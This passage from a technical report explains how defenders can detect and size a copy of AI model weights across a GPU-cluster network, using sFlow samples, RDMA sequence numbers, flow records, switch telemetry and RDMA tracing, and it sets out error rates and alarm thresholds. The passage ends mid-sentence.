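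The formula fails if the sequence numbers complete a full cycle between two samples. A queue pair that fills a 400 Gb/s port uses all 16.8 million numbers in about 1.4 seconds, and one that fills an 800 Gb/s port takes 0.7 seconds. The difference of 1.5 million could then be 18.3 million packets, or 35.1 million. Sample times are too imprecise to show which count is correct, but the sample pool can. If the whole port handled only 2.1 million packets between the two samples, one queue pair cannot have sent 18.3 million. The port's own packet counter provides the same check.

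While sampling works normally, a collector should very rarely miss a full cycle of packet sequence numbers. At 1-in-800,000, the switch takes an average of 21 samples from the 16.8 million packets in each cycle, and the chance of taking none is about one in a billion. The chance is the same at any speed, because a slower queue pair takes longer both to produce a sample and to go through its sequence numbers. A missed cycle is more likely to happen because the collector stopped for a few seconds.

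Retransmission is a more common source of error. Sohan and colleagues describe RoCEv2's recovery method as go-back-N, in which the sender returns to the missing packet after a loss and resends everything from there. The second sample may then have a lower number than the first. The formula turns a step back of 5,000 packets into a step forward of 16,772,216 packets, or 68.7 GB. Comparing the result with the sample pool exposes this error too. If the sender has already passed its old position by the time of the second sample, the formula counts each resent packet only once, so it measures the data transferred better than the port counter, which counts every resend.

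How programs use the queue pair also affects the estimate. The last packet of each write may be short, so many small writes add up to fewer bytes than the packet count suggests. If the program also reads from the other machine, its sequence numbers advance for the data coming back as well. A new connection starts from a new number. The method also needs at least two samples from each queue pair. A thief who spread 2 TB over 1,000 queue pairs would send about 488,000 packets on each, and most of the queue pairs would produce one sample or none. The defender could still group all the samples by IP address and scale them up.

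### Flow records

Many security teams already collect flow records, usually in IPFIX format. IPFIX exports summaries of flows, while sFlow exports individual packet headers. Arista's *Sampled Flow Tracking* describes a sampled version and a hardware version of flow tracking. In the sampled version, the switch selects packets at random, as in sFlow, and groups those with the same addresses, ports, protocol and virtual network into one record. Software on the switch's processor handles the samples (Hornsberger and Kamisetty, 2026). The hardware version looks up packets in a table of flows and updates the matching flows' totals.

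| | sFlow | Sampled IPFIX on Arista | Hardware IPFIX on Arista |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the switch exports | Packet headers | Flow summaries | Flow summaries |
| Packets included | 1 in N | 1 in N, by default 1 in 1,048,576 | All, in Arista's example |
| Delay before export | Up to a second | Five minutes for an active flow, 15 seconds after it stops | 30 seconds for an active flow, 60 after it stops, in the example |
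| RDMA queue pair and sequence number | Yes, with a suitable decoder | Not among the basic flow fields | Not among the fields Arista lists |
| Main restriction | Limit on samples per second | Works only while sFlow is off | Up to about 32,000 flows |

When a switch combines 610 sampled headers into one flow record, it discards the queue pairs, sequence numbers and fragments of payload. An Arista switch can run sampled IPFIX or sFlow, but not both, so a defender worried about stolen weights should normally choose sFlow, which exports the individual samples.

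Hardware tracking could do better than either of them because it would give the exact traffic from A to D. But Arista lists a four-byte field for the byte count, which can hold at most 4.3 GB. With an export every 30 seconds, any flow faster than 143 MB per second would overflow it unless the switch sends a record early. The packet count also has four bytes, but large packets at 400 Gb/s take about six minutes to fill it. It is therefore safer to calculate the bytes by multiplying the packet count by the packet size than to use the byte count.

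Arista switches sample packets at random intervals so that regular traffic patterns don't distort the results, while Nokia's IPFIX software samples at regular intervals. If a port carried only one stream of eight-packet writes and the switch sampled every 800,000th packet, every sample would come from the same position in a write, because 800,000 is a multiple of eight. The samples would then be either all first packets or all later ones. Real ports carry a mixture of traffic that breaks up this pattern, but training traffic is repetitive enough that random sampling is safer.

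Two efforts in 2026 aim to add RDMA fields to flow records. In April, Hornsberger (2026) announced RoCEv2-aware sampled flow tracking for Arista switches, which exports information about RoCEv2 flows through IPFIX. A defender should first check that the records include the destination queue pair, because without it, many connections between two servers may still share a record.

The other is the proposal by Lin and Zhang of the Chinese equipment maker H3C. Their February draft defines eight IPFIX fields for the contents of the BTH and, "if present", the source queue pair. The source queue pair field would stay empty for ordinary writes. No field covers the length of a write, because that is in the RETH, which the proposal does not cover.

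A flow record with a single sequence number is also a poor basis for counting packets, because the calculation needs two. Successive records of a long flow could supply them, but at Arista's default of five minutes between records, a fast queue pair would cycle through all its sequence numbers hundreds of times.

The draft is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard, so switches from different makers may not export these fields in the same way. Internet-Drafts expire after six months, and this one was due to expire on August 31, 2026, unless Lin and Zhang renewed it.

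### What identifies a flow when packets take many paths

Flow records work best when all the packets of a connection have the same outer header fields. Ordinary RoCEv2 comes close because each queue pair normally keeps one source port and follows one path. IETF's *AI Fabric Bench* (2026), a draft set of tests for AI networks, also covers dynamic load balancing and packet spraying, which can send packets from the same connection over different paths.

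If the switches spray the packets, the headers need not change, but each spine switch carries only part of a transfer. Samples taken at the server's switch port still cover the whole transfer. If the network card sprays the packets, it may vary the UDP source port to choose paths, and each new port number looks like a new flow.

| Transport | UDP source port | Best way to group samples | Sequence numbers |
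|---|---|---|---|
| RoCEv2 | Normally one per queue pair | IP addresses and destination queue pair | One series per queue pair |
| MRC | Can change with every packet | IP addresses and destination queue pair | One series per queue pair, across all paths |
| MetaRoCE | One per path; the card can change it | IP addresses and connection | One series per path |
| Ultra Ethernet | Can change with every packet | IP addresses and packet delivery context | One series per context |

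With MRC, the transport that OpenAI and Microsoft use, a 2 TB copy becomes 256 flows of 7.8 GB each if its queue pair cycles through 256 source ports. A report of the largest flows could easily omit the copy. 128 such queue pairs would fill an Arista table with room for about 32,000 flows.

Grouping by destination queue pair reassembles the copy, and the sequence-number method still works. In a cluster that splits each card into eight 100 Gb/s links, each leaf switch handles about an eighth of the packets. But the sequence numbers run across all eight links, so two samples from one switch show how much the card sent through all of them. The sample pool of one port is therefore no longer an upper limit, and the defender must add up all eight pools.

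Spraying also puts packets slightly out of order. Sohan and colleagues describe a limit on how far ahead of the oldest missing packet a sender may go, which also bounds the error in the count. MRC marks retransmitted packets with a bit in the BTH, so a collector can set them aside. MRC also lets switches cut the payload off a packet they would otherwise drop and forward only the headers. If a switch further along samples the shortened packet, the recorded length will be much too small.

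The standard 128-byte sample is barely long enough to include the BTH in MRC as OpenAI and Microsoft use it. With two IPv6 headers, the BTH ends at byte 114, which leaves 14 bytes. Every MRC write packet also has headers with the memory address and key, but these are too long for the remaining space. A 256-byte sample should include them.

The new MetaRoCE transport makes the counting harder. *MetaRoCE* (Srinivasan, Spring and colleagues, 2026) introduced it in August for Meta's own clusters and released the specification for others to use. Each connection has several paths, each with its own source port and packet numbering. Two samples with the same addresses may therefore come from different paths, and subtracting one packet number from the other would give a meaningless result. The collector has to separate the paths, count the packets on each and add up the results. The source port doesn't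 reliably identify a path, because the card can change it at any time to avoid a bad route. If a connection spread 2 TB over 64 paths, each path would still produce nine or ten samples at a sampling rate of 1 in 800,000, so the method could work with a decoder that recognizes the paths.

Ultra Ethernet, an open standard from a consortium of technology companies, replaces the queue pair with a packet delivery context. The network card opens a context when it has messages to send and can close it afterward. A later context may reuse its number, so an investigator needs both the number and the time to identify a transfer. Ultra Ethernet's message header also includes a job number, which RoCEv2 lacks, so a sample could link a packet to a particular job. The standard is still changing, and the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) list July corrections to how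 cards handle retransmission when a context closes.

The agent on the switch can stay the same for all these transports because it only copies the first bytes of each sampled packet, but the decoder at the collector has to change. Another advantage of sFlow over flow records is that a defender who keeps the raw samples can decode them again when better software becomes available.

### Packet sampling on InfiniBand

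InfiniBand nearly got the same capability. *sFlow support in InfiniBand* (Almog, 2013) proposed extending sFlow to InfiniBand packets and port counters. Almog worked for Mellanox, the main maker of InfiniBand switches, which NVIDIA later bought. A second draft, *sFlow InfiniBand Structures* (June 2013), defines optional records for InfiniBand headers, including the header that contains the source and destination LIDs. Existing collectors could skip any of these records they didn't recognize.

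No InfiniBand switch appears to have implemented the proposal. NVIDIA documents sFlow for its Ethernet switch systems Onyx and Cumulus Linux, but apparently not for its InfiniBand switches. The InfiniBand packet format would allow useful sampling, since it has the same BTH as RoCEv2 and a 128-byte sample would easily include it. Without switch support, a defender who wants packet headers from an InfiniBand fabric has to capture them at the network cards or tap the links.

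## What a packet sample can prove about a transfer

NVIDIA's default sampling rate for an 800 Gb/s port is 1 in 800,000 packets. At that rate, a 2 TB copy produces about 610 samples, which is enough for a defender to estimate the copy's size and calculate the margin of error. The defender can use the same mathematics to work out the chance that a transfer leaves no samples, which matters when someone offers an empty log as evidence that no transfer took place.

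### Volume, error and the chance of a miss

The formulas assume that the switch selects each packet independently, with a probability of 1 in N, and that the defender knows the packet size. On average, each sample then represents N packets:

estimated volume = *c* × N × packet size

Here *c* is the number of samples from the transfer. *Sampling for Passive Internet Measurement* (Duffield, 2004) shows that this kind of estimate is unbiased, meaning that it may be too high or too low in any one case but is right on average.

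The size of the error depends on how much *c* varies by chance. If a transfer has *m* packets, the number of samples follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from *m* tosses of a coin that lands heads once in N tosses. The mean is *m*/N. The variance is almost the same number when N is large, so the standard deviation is about the square root of *c*. With 30 samples or more, about 95 percent of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. As a share of the estimate, that is:

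95 percent relative error ≈ 1.96 / √*c*

The formula doesn't include the total traffic on the link. In *Packet Sampling Basics*, Phaal and Panchen give the example of a switch that carries 40,000 packets a second and samples 0.0025 percent of them. Its estimates are as accurate as those from a switch that carries 400 packets a second and samples 0.25 percent. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. In another of their examples, the error falls from 65 percent with 9 samples to 33 percent with 36.

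To find the chance of a miss, note that each packet escapes selection with probability 1 − 1/N. All *m* packets escape with probability (1 − 1/N)^*m*, which for large N is very close to:

chance of no samples ≈ e^(−*m*/N)

Real packets vary in size. To account for this, *VPC Flow Logs* (Sachs and Raz, 2025), an explanation of Google Cloud's traffic records, replaces 1/√*c* in the error formula with √((1 + CV²)/*c*), where CV is the standard deviation of the packet sizes divided by their mean. If a program sends writes of 6,144 bytes, each takes one packet of 4,096 bytes and one of 2,048. The CV is then one third, which makes the error about 5 percent larger for the same number of samples, for example 11.8 percent instead of 11.2.

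Smaller packets also mean more packets per terabyte, and so more samples. Duffield accounts for both effects and shows that, for a given number of bytes, the error is never larger than it would be if every packet had the maximum size. Calculating with 4,096 bytes, the largest RoCE payload, therefore gives the worst case for packet size.

### How large a transfer has to be

At 1-in-800,000 and 4,096 bytes per packet, each sample represents about 3.3 GB.

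| Size of transfer | Packets | Expected samples | 95 percent error | Chance of no samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB | 488 million | 610 | 8% | Practically zero |
| 1 TB | 244 million | 305 | 11% | Practically zero |
| 100 GB | 24 million | 31 | 35% | Practically zero |
| 10 GB | 2.4 million | 3 | Too few samples for the formula | 5% |
| 1 GB | 244,000 | 0.3 | Too few samples for the formula | 74% |

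The typical error (one standard deviation) for a 2 TB copy is about 4 percent. The 8 percent in the table is the margin that covers 95 percent of cases.

When there are very few samples, the defender can calculate a range directly from the probabilities. Three samples are consistent with a transfer of 2 to 29 GB, and a single sample with one of 83 MB to 18 GB. Software that scales up one sample and reports "3.3 GB" implies false precision.

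A defender who finds no samples from A to D can still rule out a transfer larger than 9.8 GB with 95 percent confidence. The chance of no samples falls to 5 percent when *m* is about three times N, or 2.4 million packets, which is 9.8 GB. For 99.9 percent confidence, the limit is 22.6 GB. Sampling 1 in 10,000 packets on the ports of the servers that store the weights would lower the 95 percent limit to 123 MB.

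The estimate improves if the defender also has the port's exact total and uses the samples only to divide it among destinations. Duffield shows that this multiplies the error by √(1 − *r*), where *r* is the transfer's share of the traffic. In the ring example, 40 percent of the 5 TB that A sent went to D. With about 610 samples addressed to D, the estimate is 2 TB, give or take 0.12 TB.

### Slow copies and busy links

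None of these formulas includes time, and Sachs and Raz make the same point about Google's records. A 1 TB copy produces about 305 samples whether it takes 11 seconds or a day. Copying slowly can avoid triggering an alarm based on data rates, but it doesn't reduce the number of samples.

A longer monitoring period adds samples of other traffic. A port running at full speed produces about 330 samples in 11 seconds, and a copy that takes 11 seconds accounts for nearly all of them. In a day, the same port produces about 2.6 million samples, and only one in 8,500 belongs to the copy.

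Whether the copy stands out then depends on which machines normally exchange data. Suppose A and D never do. When the defender groups the day's samples by sender and receiver, the copy is obvious even on a busy port, because its 305 samples appear in a group that is normally empty and the other 2.6 million fall into other groups.

Meehan tested a similar case in 2017 for Kentik, a company that sells traffic analysis, and reported it in *Accuracy in Low-Volume NetFlow Sampling*. A script sent about 560 packets a second through a router that was carrying 20 million packets a second and sampling 1 in 10,000. After filtering for the two machines, Meehan measured an average of 547 packets a second, 2 percent too low. The estimate was this close partly by luck, because the stream would have produced only about 200 samples an hour, for an error of about 14 percent, and Meehan describes the test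 window as relatively short. But the stream was clearly visible at less than 0.003 percent of the traffic.

Now suppose that A sends D 100 TB of training data every day, spread evenly. This produces about 30,500 samples, and chance moves the count up or down by as much as 340, the equivalent of 1.1 TB. The defender couldn't distinguish an extra 1 TB spread over the day from this variation, even if the training job sent exactly the same amount every day. If the defender can compare the count only with the previous day's, both counts vary by chance, and the margin grows to about 1.6 TB.

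On a busy pair, a fast copy is much easier to find than a slow one. In 11 seconds, A's normal traffic to D would produce about four samples, and the copy would add 305. The defender should therefore compare counts over short periods as well as whole days. Training traffic comes in bursts, so this comparison is harder than it would seem from the averages.

Security researchers often criticize random sampling for missing attacks. Papastergiou, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *XNET*, argue that it favors large flows and popular machines, while malware often communicates through small flows to rarely contacted machines. The bias toward large flows helps in detecting stolen weights, because a 2 TB copy is a very large flow.

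XNET keeps every packet to or from rarely contacted outside addresses and only some of the rest. On a university internet link carrying up to 87 Gb/s, it cut the traffic sent for analysis by up to 84 percent without losing packets. It runs on an ordinary server and handles up to 100 Gb/s, so it would suit the data center's outside link better than the compute fabric.

Some switches can apply a similar idea inside the fabric. McKee and colleagues show a Linux rule that makes the switch chip sample 1 in 300 packets sent to a single address. If the chip supports it, a defender could write such rules for pairs of machines that should never exchange data. The rules would produce no samples until a forbidden transfer began, and finding none would rule out a transfer larger than about 4 MB with 95 percent confidence. A fast copy could exceed the switch's limit on samples per second, but the defender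 would know about the contact by then.

### Checking thousands of pairs

A defender who doesn't know which servers to watch has to check every pair, and when there are many pairs, some will produce a sample by chance. A cluster of 1,000 servers has 999,000 combinations of sender and receiver. Suppose each combination carries 10 MB a day in full-size packets for some harmless reason, such as checking that a connection works. Each has only a 0.3 percent chance of producing a sample on a given day, but about 3,000 of them will produce at least one. Software that estimates traffic by scaling up the samples would report about 3,000 transfers of 3.3 GB each.

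| Alarm threshold, in samples per pair per day | False alarms | Chance of catching a 10 GB transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 3,000 a day | 95% |
| 2 | About 5 a day | 81% |
| 3 | About one every seven months | 59% |

With any of these thresholds, a 100 GB transfer is practically certain to raise an alarm. A threshold of three therefore works well for large models, even if a thief sends one in pieces. If the thief sent 5 GB to each of 400 servers, about 80 of the transfers would raise alarms. If the sender is normally quiet, an operator could then add up all its samples and estimate the total at roughly 2 TB.

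These false alarms come from real packets, so the two machines were in contact, but sampling can make a harmless contact look like a large transfer.

With busy pairs, the problem is false alarms. Suppose each of the 1,000 servers has ten regular partners and sends 100 TB a day to each. If the defender raises an alarm whenever a count is more than 1.96 standard deviations above normal, about 250 of the 10,000 pairs will trigger false alarms each day. To keep the chance of any false alarm to 5 percent a day, the defender needs a threshold of about 4.4 standard deviations, or 2.5 TB. A 2 TB copy spread over the day would usually go undetected. The defender can detect somewhat smaller copies by checking fewer pairs, starting with those that include a server holding the weights.

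### When several switches sample the same copy

If leaf 1, a spine switch and leaf 2 each sample a 1 TB copy from A to D at 1 in 800,000, they produce about 915 samples instead of the 305 that one switch would produce. A collector that scales up every sample and adds the results would report 3 TB. Some switches sample packets both entering and leaving, which can double the figure.

Averaging the three estimates uses all the samples without double counting. The error falls from 11 percent to 6.5 percent, and the upper limit on the transfer's size when the log is empty falls from 9.8 GB to 3.3 GB. If packets spread over several spine switches, the defender first has to add those switches' estimates, because each switch carried a different part of the copy. Averaging doesn't help when both servers are on the same leaf switch, since only that switch handles their traffic.

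A plain average of the switches' estimates can be less accurate than the best single estimate if the switches sample at different rates. Suppose leaf 1 samples 1 in 10,000 packets and the spine 1 in 800,000. For a 1 TB copy, the leaf's estimate has an error of about 1.3 percent and the spine's 11 percent. Their average has an error of 5.6 percent, more than four times the leaf's.

Duffield, Lund and Thorup show in *Optimal Combination of Sampled Network Measurements* that the best way to combine estimates is to weight each one in inverse proportion to its variance. When every switch samples its packets uniformly, this amounts to adding up the samples from all the switches and dividing by the sum of their sampling probabilities.

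They also warn against estimating the variances from the samples themselves. A switch that happened to take few samples may appear to have a very small variance, so its poor estimate dominates the result. In the extreme case, a switch with no samples gives an estimate of zero with an apparent variance of zero, and software that gave that estimate full weight would report that no copy took place. Using the known sampling rates avoids this.

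The collector sFlow-RT can report either the largest value from any one port or the sum of the values from all ports (Phaal, 2024, *sFlow-RT prometheus extension overestimating incoming bytes*). The sum counts the same packets several times. The largest value avoids this, but if a card splits a transfer evenly over eight links, the largest value is only about an eighth of the total. A defender has to know which setting the collector used before quoting its figures.

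Network researchers have also tried to stop switches from sampling the same packet more than once, which *Coordinated Sampling in SDNs with Dynamic Flow Rates* (2024) notes may happen when switches don't coordinate. This hardly matters at a sampling rate of 1 in 800,000, because even with three switches on the path, two of them would sample the same packet in only about 1 in 400 copies of 2 TB.

### Lost samples and poor randomness

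Samples can be lost on the way to the collector, which Duffield treats as a further round of sampling. If half the samples are lost at random, a sampling rate of 1 in 800,000 effectively becomes 1 in 1.6 million. The error in the estimated size of a 1 TB copy then rises from 11 to 16 percent, and the upper limit on the size of a transfer that left no samples in the log doubles to 19.6 GB. Using the sample pool to scale up the remaining samples corrects the volume estimate on average but cannot restore the lost precision.

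The correction also assumes that the loss affects all traffic equally. Suppose someone copies 2 TB while the collector is stopped for 30 seconds. The sample pool includes the copy's packets, but none of its samples arrive, so the formula credits the 2 TB to whichever destinations appeared in the samples before and after the gap. To catch this, the defender can look for periods when the pool grew by far more than 800,000 packets per sample and treat estimates for those periods as unreliable.

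Selecting every Nth packet can bias the results when traffic is repetitive, and Duffield warns that someone who can predict the selection might be able to avoid it. Selecting the next packet after a fixed amount of time was consistently less accurate than selecting by packet count in the experiments Duffield reviews, because it underrepresents bursts. A device that took 30 samples a second at regular times would collect as many from a nearly idle port as from a full one, so the count would no longer indicate volume.

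### How accurate sampled data has been

Tests on real traffic broadly support the error formula. *Packet Sampling for Flow Accounting* (Zseby, Hirsch and Claise, 2008) sampled 5 percent of the packets in recorded internet traffic and repeated the test 1,000 times for each sampling method. In one recording with 79,383 flows, random sampling could measure only 72 of them to within 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, which matched the theoretical prediction. Picking one random packet from each block of 20 also gave 72, and picking packets at regular intervals gave 83.

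The results look poor because most of the flows were small. Keeping the error to 5 percent requires about 1,540 samples, so a flow needs about 31,000 packets if 1 in 20 is sampled. If 1 in 800,000 is sampled, the transfer needs to be about 5 TB.

*Observations on Cisco sampled NetFlow* (2005) compared a router's sampled flow records with complete recordings of its packets and found that the sampling worked correctly.

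*Revealing Utilization at Internet Interconnection Points* (Feamster, 2016) compared one day of flow records, sampled at 1 in 8,000, with byte counters on 250 links between a large internet provider and other networks. On average, the byte totals estimated from the records were 98 percent of the counters' totals, with a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points. One possible reason for the shortfall is that flow records usually leave out the Ethernet header, which port counters include.

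The spread is much wider than random selection can explain. Chance alone would produce it only if each figure came from about 110 samples, drawn from fewer than a million packets, and a busy link of this kind carries that many in seconds. Other errors must have contributed, such as missing records or measurement periods that didn't quite match. The formula therefore gives the smallest error a defender should expect from a real monitoring system.

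Accuracy figures from other networks also depend on much heavier sampling. Sachs and Raz calculate that Google's records are accurate to within about 1 percent for 100 million packets, even on hosts with some of the lowest sampling rates. Their figures imply that those hosts sample roughly 1 packet in 800. On a fabric that samples 1 in 800,000, the same 100 million packets (410 GB) would produce 125 samples and an error of 18 percent.

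An operator can measure its system's accuracy by copying a file of known size between two quiet servers. If it copies a 1 TB file 20 times and many more than one of the estimates are off by over 11 percent, something other than chance is affecting the estimates.

### Claims that samples support

A single sample is good evidence of contact between two machines because it contains both their addresses. A sender can forge its IP address, but if only one server is attached to the port where the packet entered, the packet came from that server. The sample doesn't show that the destination server accepted the packet. A sampled acknowledgment or read response from the destination's port would show that its network card was taking part in the transfer.

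With a few dozen samples or more, the defender can also estimate the volume. For the 2 TB copy, 610 samples support an estimate of 1.84 to 2.16 TB, provided the pair had no other traffic or the defender can reliably subtract it.

How precisely samples can time a copy depends on the copy's speed. At 92 GB per second, a sample arrives every 36 milliseconds on average, so the agent's one-second precision is the main limit. If the same copy takes a day, the average gap is over two minutes, and the first sample could easily come five minutes after the start.

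### Claims that samples don't support

Headers cannot identify the content of a transfer, but unencrypted fragments of payload can help. If each of the 610 samples contained 74 bytes that matched the weights file, nearly everything A sent must have come from that file. But the fragments would total only 45 kilobytes.

Samples also cannot prove that a copy was complete. The volume estimate is too rough to distinguish 2 TB from 1.95 TB. Even if the matching fragments came from all parts of the file, a missing piece of several gigabytes could fall between two of them. Sequence numbers give a more precise size, but they don't show that the right data arrived or that anyone saved it.

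Packet samples also can't show why someone made a transfer. An engineer who moves a model to a new storage server and a thief who copies it there can produce the same packets. Job records and the account that started the program may distinguish the two.

A lack of samples is weak evidence against a small transfer. Copying a model with 4 billion parameters at two bytes each, an 8 GB file, would leave no samples about 9 percent of the time. An exchange of 100 packets, enough to test whether a server will accept a connection, has a 1 in 8,000 chance of appearing in the samples. Because sampling nearly always misses events of a few packets, InMon, the company behind sFlow, recommends reporting dropped packets separately instead of relying on sampling to catch them.

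## Streaming telemetry from switches and network cards

Streaming telemetry can reveal short bursts that disappear in 300-second counter averages. In polling, the older method, the collector requests each reading. With streaming, the switch sends measurements without waiting for a request, either at a set interval or whenever something changes. In a post about its Spectrum-X Ethernet products, NVIDIA argues that polling every few seconds or minutes misses faults that last milliseconds.

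Copying a 2 TB model takes at least several seconds, so a defender doesn't need millisecond readings to notice the transfer. Faster readings show more precisely when the copy started and stopped, and whether one port's output rose and fell with another's input.

### From subscription to storage

With gNMI, a common protocol for streaming telemetry, the collector connects to the switch and subscribes to specific data. gNMI arranges everything the switch can report as a tree, and each subscription names a path in the tree and an interval. Juniper's *Telemetry and Monitoring*, a guide to AI cluster networks that use the company's Junos software, lists the subscriptions on one leaf switch. The switch sends queue and port data every 2 seconds, the shortest regular interval in the example, and port status every 120 seconds. It encodes some of the data as JSON text and some as protocol buffers,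 a compact binary format. The table of hardware addresses has an interval of zero, which in Junos means the switch sends changes as they happen. A defender could use that table to see when an unfamiliar network card first appeared.

With OpenTelemetry, the operator gives the switch the collector's address, and the switch opens the connection. NVIDIA's *Open Telemetry Export* lists one second as both the default and the shortest interval for port counters on Cumulus Linux. The operator has to turn on both the export and the port statistics. The operator can also label each port, for example "Server 10 connection", so an investigator doesn't have to work out the cabling later.

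| System | Main data | Shortest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Junos, in Juniper's example | Port and queue counters | 2 seconds |
| OpenTelemetry on Cumulus Linux | Port counters | 1 second |
| High-frequency telemetry on Cumulus Linux | Bytes, packets and queue occupancy | 100 microseconds |
| Counter histograms on Cumulus Linux | How often readings fell in each range | 128 nanoseconds between readings, with less frequent exports |

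Collecting this data at ordinary intervals takes little hardware. NVIDIA's *OpenTelemetry Best Practices* estimates that a fabric of about 50 switches, read every 15 to 30 seconds, needs one or two collectors with one CPU and 1 GB of memory each. The database needs eight small containers with one CPU and 2 GB each, plus capacity for queries. If the load grows in proportion, one-second readings would need 120 to 240 database containers. Each switch should send its readings to only one collector, or they can arrive out of order.

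### Readings every 100 microseconds

NVIDIA's *High Frequency Telemetry* describes a faster system for the company's Spectrum-4 and later switches. It can read byte counters, packet counters and queue occupancy every 100 microseconds, though the default is 5 milliseconds. Reading one counter on one port every 100 microseconds produces about 90 MB in ten seconds, or 900 bytes per reading. At that rate, a Spectrum-4 switch with 128 ports at 400 Gb/s would produce 2.3 GB per second if it streamed the sent-byte and received-byte counters for every port.

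A streaming session can last at most an hour before the operator has to restart it. The system also doesn't work on ports that use eight lanes, so on a Spectrum-4 switch the operator has to split each 800 Gb/s port first. These restrictions make the system better suited to short investigations than to permanent monitoring.

An alarm based on one-second counters could start a high-frequency recording automatically. NVIDIA warns that a scheduled recording may begin two or three seconds late. If the alarm takes one second and the recording starts three seconds late, it would miss the first four seconds of a copy, leaving 18 seconds of a 22-second copy but only two of a six-second one.

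Frequent readings can make port totals much more useful for working out which server sent data to which. Over 30 seconds, nearly every server in a training job sends and receives something, but in a single millisecond many may send and receive nothing while their accelerators calculate. If only server A sends in that millisecond and only server D receives, the data went from A to D. A copy at 92 GB per second would move 92 MB in each millisecond.

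The switches' clocks have to agree closely for this comparison. NVIDIA recommends the Precision Time Protocol (PTP) over the older NTP. PTP keeps timestamps accurate to the microsecond. An error of one millisecond would shift the data by ten 100-microsecond readings. However, NVIDIA's *What's New* lists PTP as unsupported in Cumulus Linux 5.18.0 on a new switch with 128 ports at 800 Gb/s.

### Queues, congestion and dropped packets

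Switch makers built most of these measurements to diagnose slow training jobs. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a language model's training traffic dropped sharply at irregular intervals. Counters on the network cards showed retransmitted packets, and engineers used switch telemetry to trace the problem to errors on one port. Traffic recovered after they disabled the port. The same data can also help investigate a copy, but almost none of it includes addresses.

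A histogram counts how many readings fell into each range of values. NVIDIA's *ASIC Monitoring* recommends histograms for finding short bursts and packet buffers that are close to overflowing. NVIDIA's default interval between traffic counter readings is 1,024 nanoseconds, about the time an 800 Gb/s port takes to send 24 full-size packets. A steady transfer would put most readings in the high ranges, while bursts would also produce many readings near zero. The histogram doesn't keep the order of the readings, but by default each export covers only the time since the last one, so an investigator can still tell in which period the traffic occurred.

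A switch can also send a notification when a queue grows past a chosen size. The notification identifies the port and traffic class, but Cumulus waits ten seconds by default before sending another, so a 22-second copy that caused constant congestion would produce two or three. NVIDIA's InfiniBand switch software has commands for "top talker" records, which NVIDIA associates with buffer thresholds. The term normally means the largest senders, so these records could be valuable on a network without packet sampling, but a defender should test which fields they contain.

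With explicit congestion notification (ECN), a switch with a long queue marks the IP headers of passing packets, and the receiver notifies the sender, which then slows down. Operators use the number of marks to tune how quickly senders react. Either a large copy or many servers sending gradients to one receiver can increase this number, and the count doesn't include packet addresses. A sampled packet includes its addresses and its ECN mark, so samples can help show which transfers passed through the congested queue.

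Pause frames prevent packet loss by telling the neighboring device to briefly stop sending one class of traffic. Operators monitor them because one slow receiver can hold up traffic across several switches. If a server sends many pause frames during a copy, its network card probably can't take in data fast enough. The receiver might be a machine with slow memory or a poor connection between its card and processor, but a faulty training server would produce the same pattern.

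Drop counters help operators find lost packets and configuration mistakes. Cumulus counts drops by reason, such as arriving on the wrong virtual network, breaking a policy rule, or waiting too long in a queue. The first two are the most relevant to detecting a thief who is testing what a server can reach. Cumulus can also export how many packets and bytes matched an access list, every five seconds by default. These counts show that traffic matched a rule, but unlike sFlow's dropped-packet reports, they don't include addresses.

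With in-band telemetry, each switch adds a short record to a packet as it passes. The record can include the switch's identity, the ports, the time and the queue length. The last switch removes the records and sends them to a collector, so an engineer can find the hop that delayed the packet. The records can also show the packet's exact route, which is otherwise hard to reconstruct when switches spread traffic over many paths.

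The extra data takes up network capacity. Four 4-byte fields from each of three switches add 48 bytes plus headers, a little over 1 percent of a full-size packet, so operators may prefer to record only some packets. In the OpenAI and Microsoft clusters, the outer IPv6 address already encodes the route, so an ordinary packet sample shows the route too.

### Tracing RDMA on the server

None of these switch measurements identifies the program that sent the data, but tracing software on the server can do so by recording the individual requests a program sends to the network card.

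*SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026) presents a tool that records calls to the functions programs use to set up queue pairs and send data on both InfiniBand and RoCE. The tool wraps these functions, recording each call and passing it on, so the programs need no changes.

This method doesn't work by itself when a GPU sends data without help from the server's processor. The GPU writes a request in its own memory, then notifies the network card by writing to a register on the card called a doorbell. SigmaTrace gives the GPU the address of an ordinary memory page instead of the doorbell's address. A thread on the server's processor watches that page, records the time, starts copying the request and forwards the write to the real doorbell. The copied request contains the remote memory address, the remote key and the number of bytes, which packet samples rarely include.

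Baydamirli and Unat measured the slowdown on up to 32 servers with 128 GPUs, using an all-reduce benchmark over 400 Gb/s InfiniBand. The table gives the results for 1 MB messages, with trace sizes from the 32-server run.

| Mode | What it records | Slowdown | Trace size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | Total data by source and destination, without times | Under 1.5% | 3.5 MB |
| Simple | Timed operations, without the most frequent events | Under 1.5% | 1.7 GB |
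| Full | Every supported event | 8–13% | 13 GB |

With 128 MB messages, every mode slowed the benchmark by less than 2 percent, but the full trace grew to 81 GB. Tracing adds more overhead when a GPU starts the transfers. In a worst-case test with four GPUs sharing one card, forwarding the doorbell made each operation take 2 to 4 percent longer, and also reading the requests raised the total to 22 to 46 percent. A graph search program ran 11.5 percent slower.

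Aggregate mode therefore has low enough overhead to leave on, but it records no timestamps, so it can't separate a 22-second copy from the rest of a long job. Simple mode can, but it produces much larger files.

In another test, Baydamirli and Unat traced DeepSeek-V3 answering 200 requests on four servers. One server sent 15.9 GB to another and received 12.3 GB back. The researchers left out the traffic that distributed the model's weights because they wanted to study how evenly the servers shared the work. A security team would keep that traffic and compare it with the amount the job should have needed.

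SigmaTrace has an important gap as a security tool. It traces only programs started with it, and it can't wrap functions built into a program instead of loaded from a shared library, so a thief can use such a program to avoid being traced. It also records requests at the machine that makes them, so if D reads the weights from A's memory, a trace of A's programs won't include the read requests.

### Monitoring collective operations in production

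Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library*, describe VCCL, a modified version of NVIDIA's NCCL that they have used in clusters of up to 24,000 GPUs. Their customers wanted to know whether the network was causing training slowdowns. The hardware counters in production clusters report about once a second at best, whereas many collective operations finish within milliseconds.

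VCCL records when a program posts each request and when the card reports that it has finished. Timing one message at a time gives unstable results, because the message may wait behind others. VCCL therefore groups consecutive messages into a sliding window:

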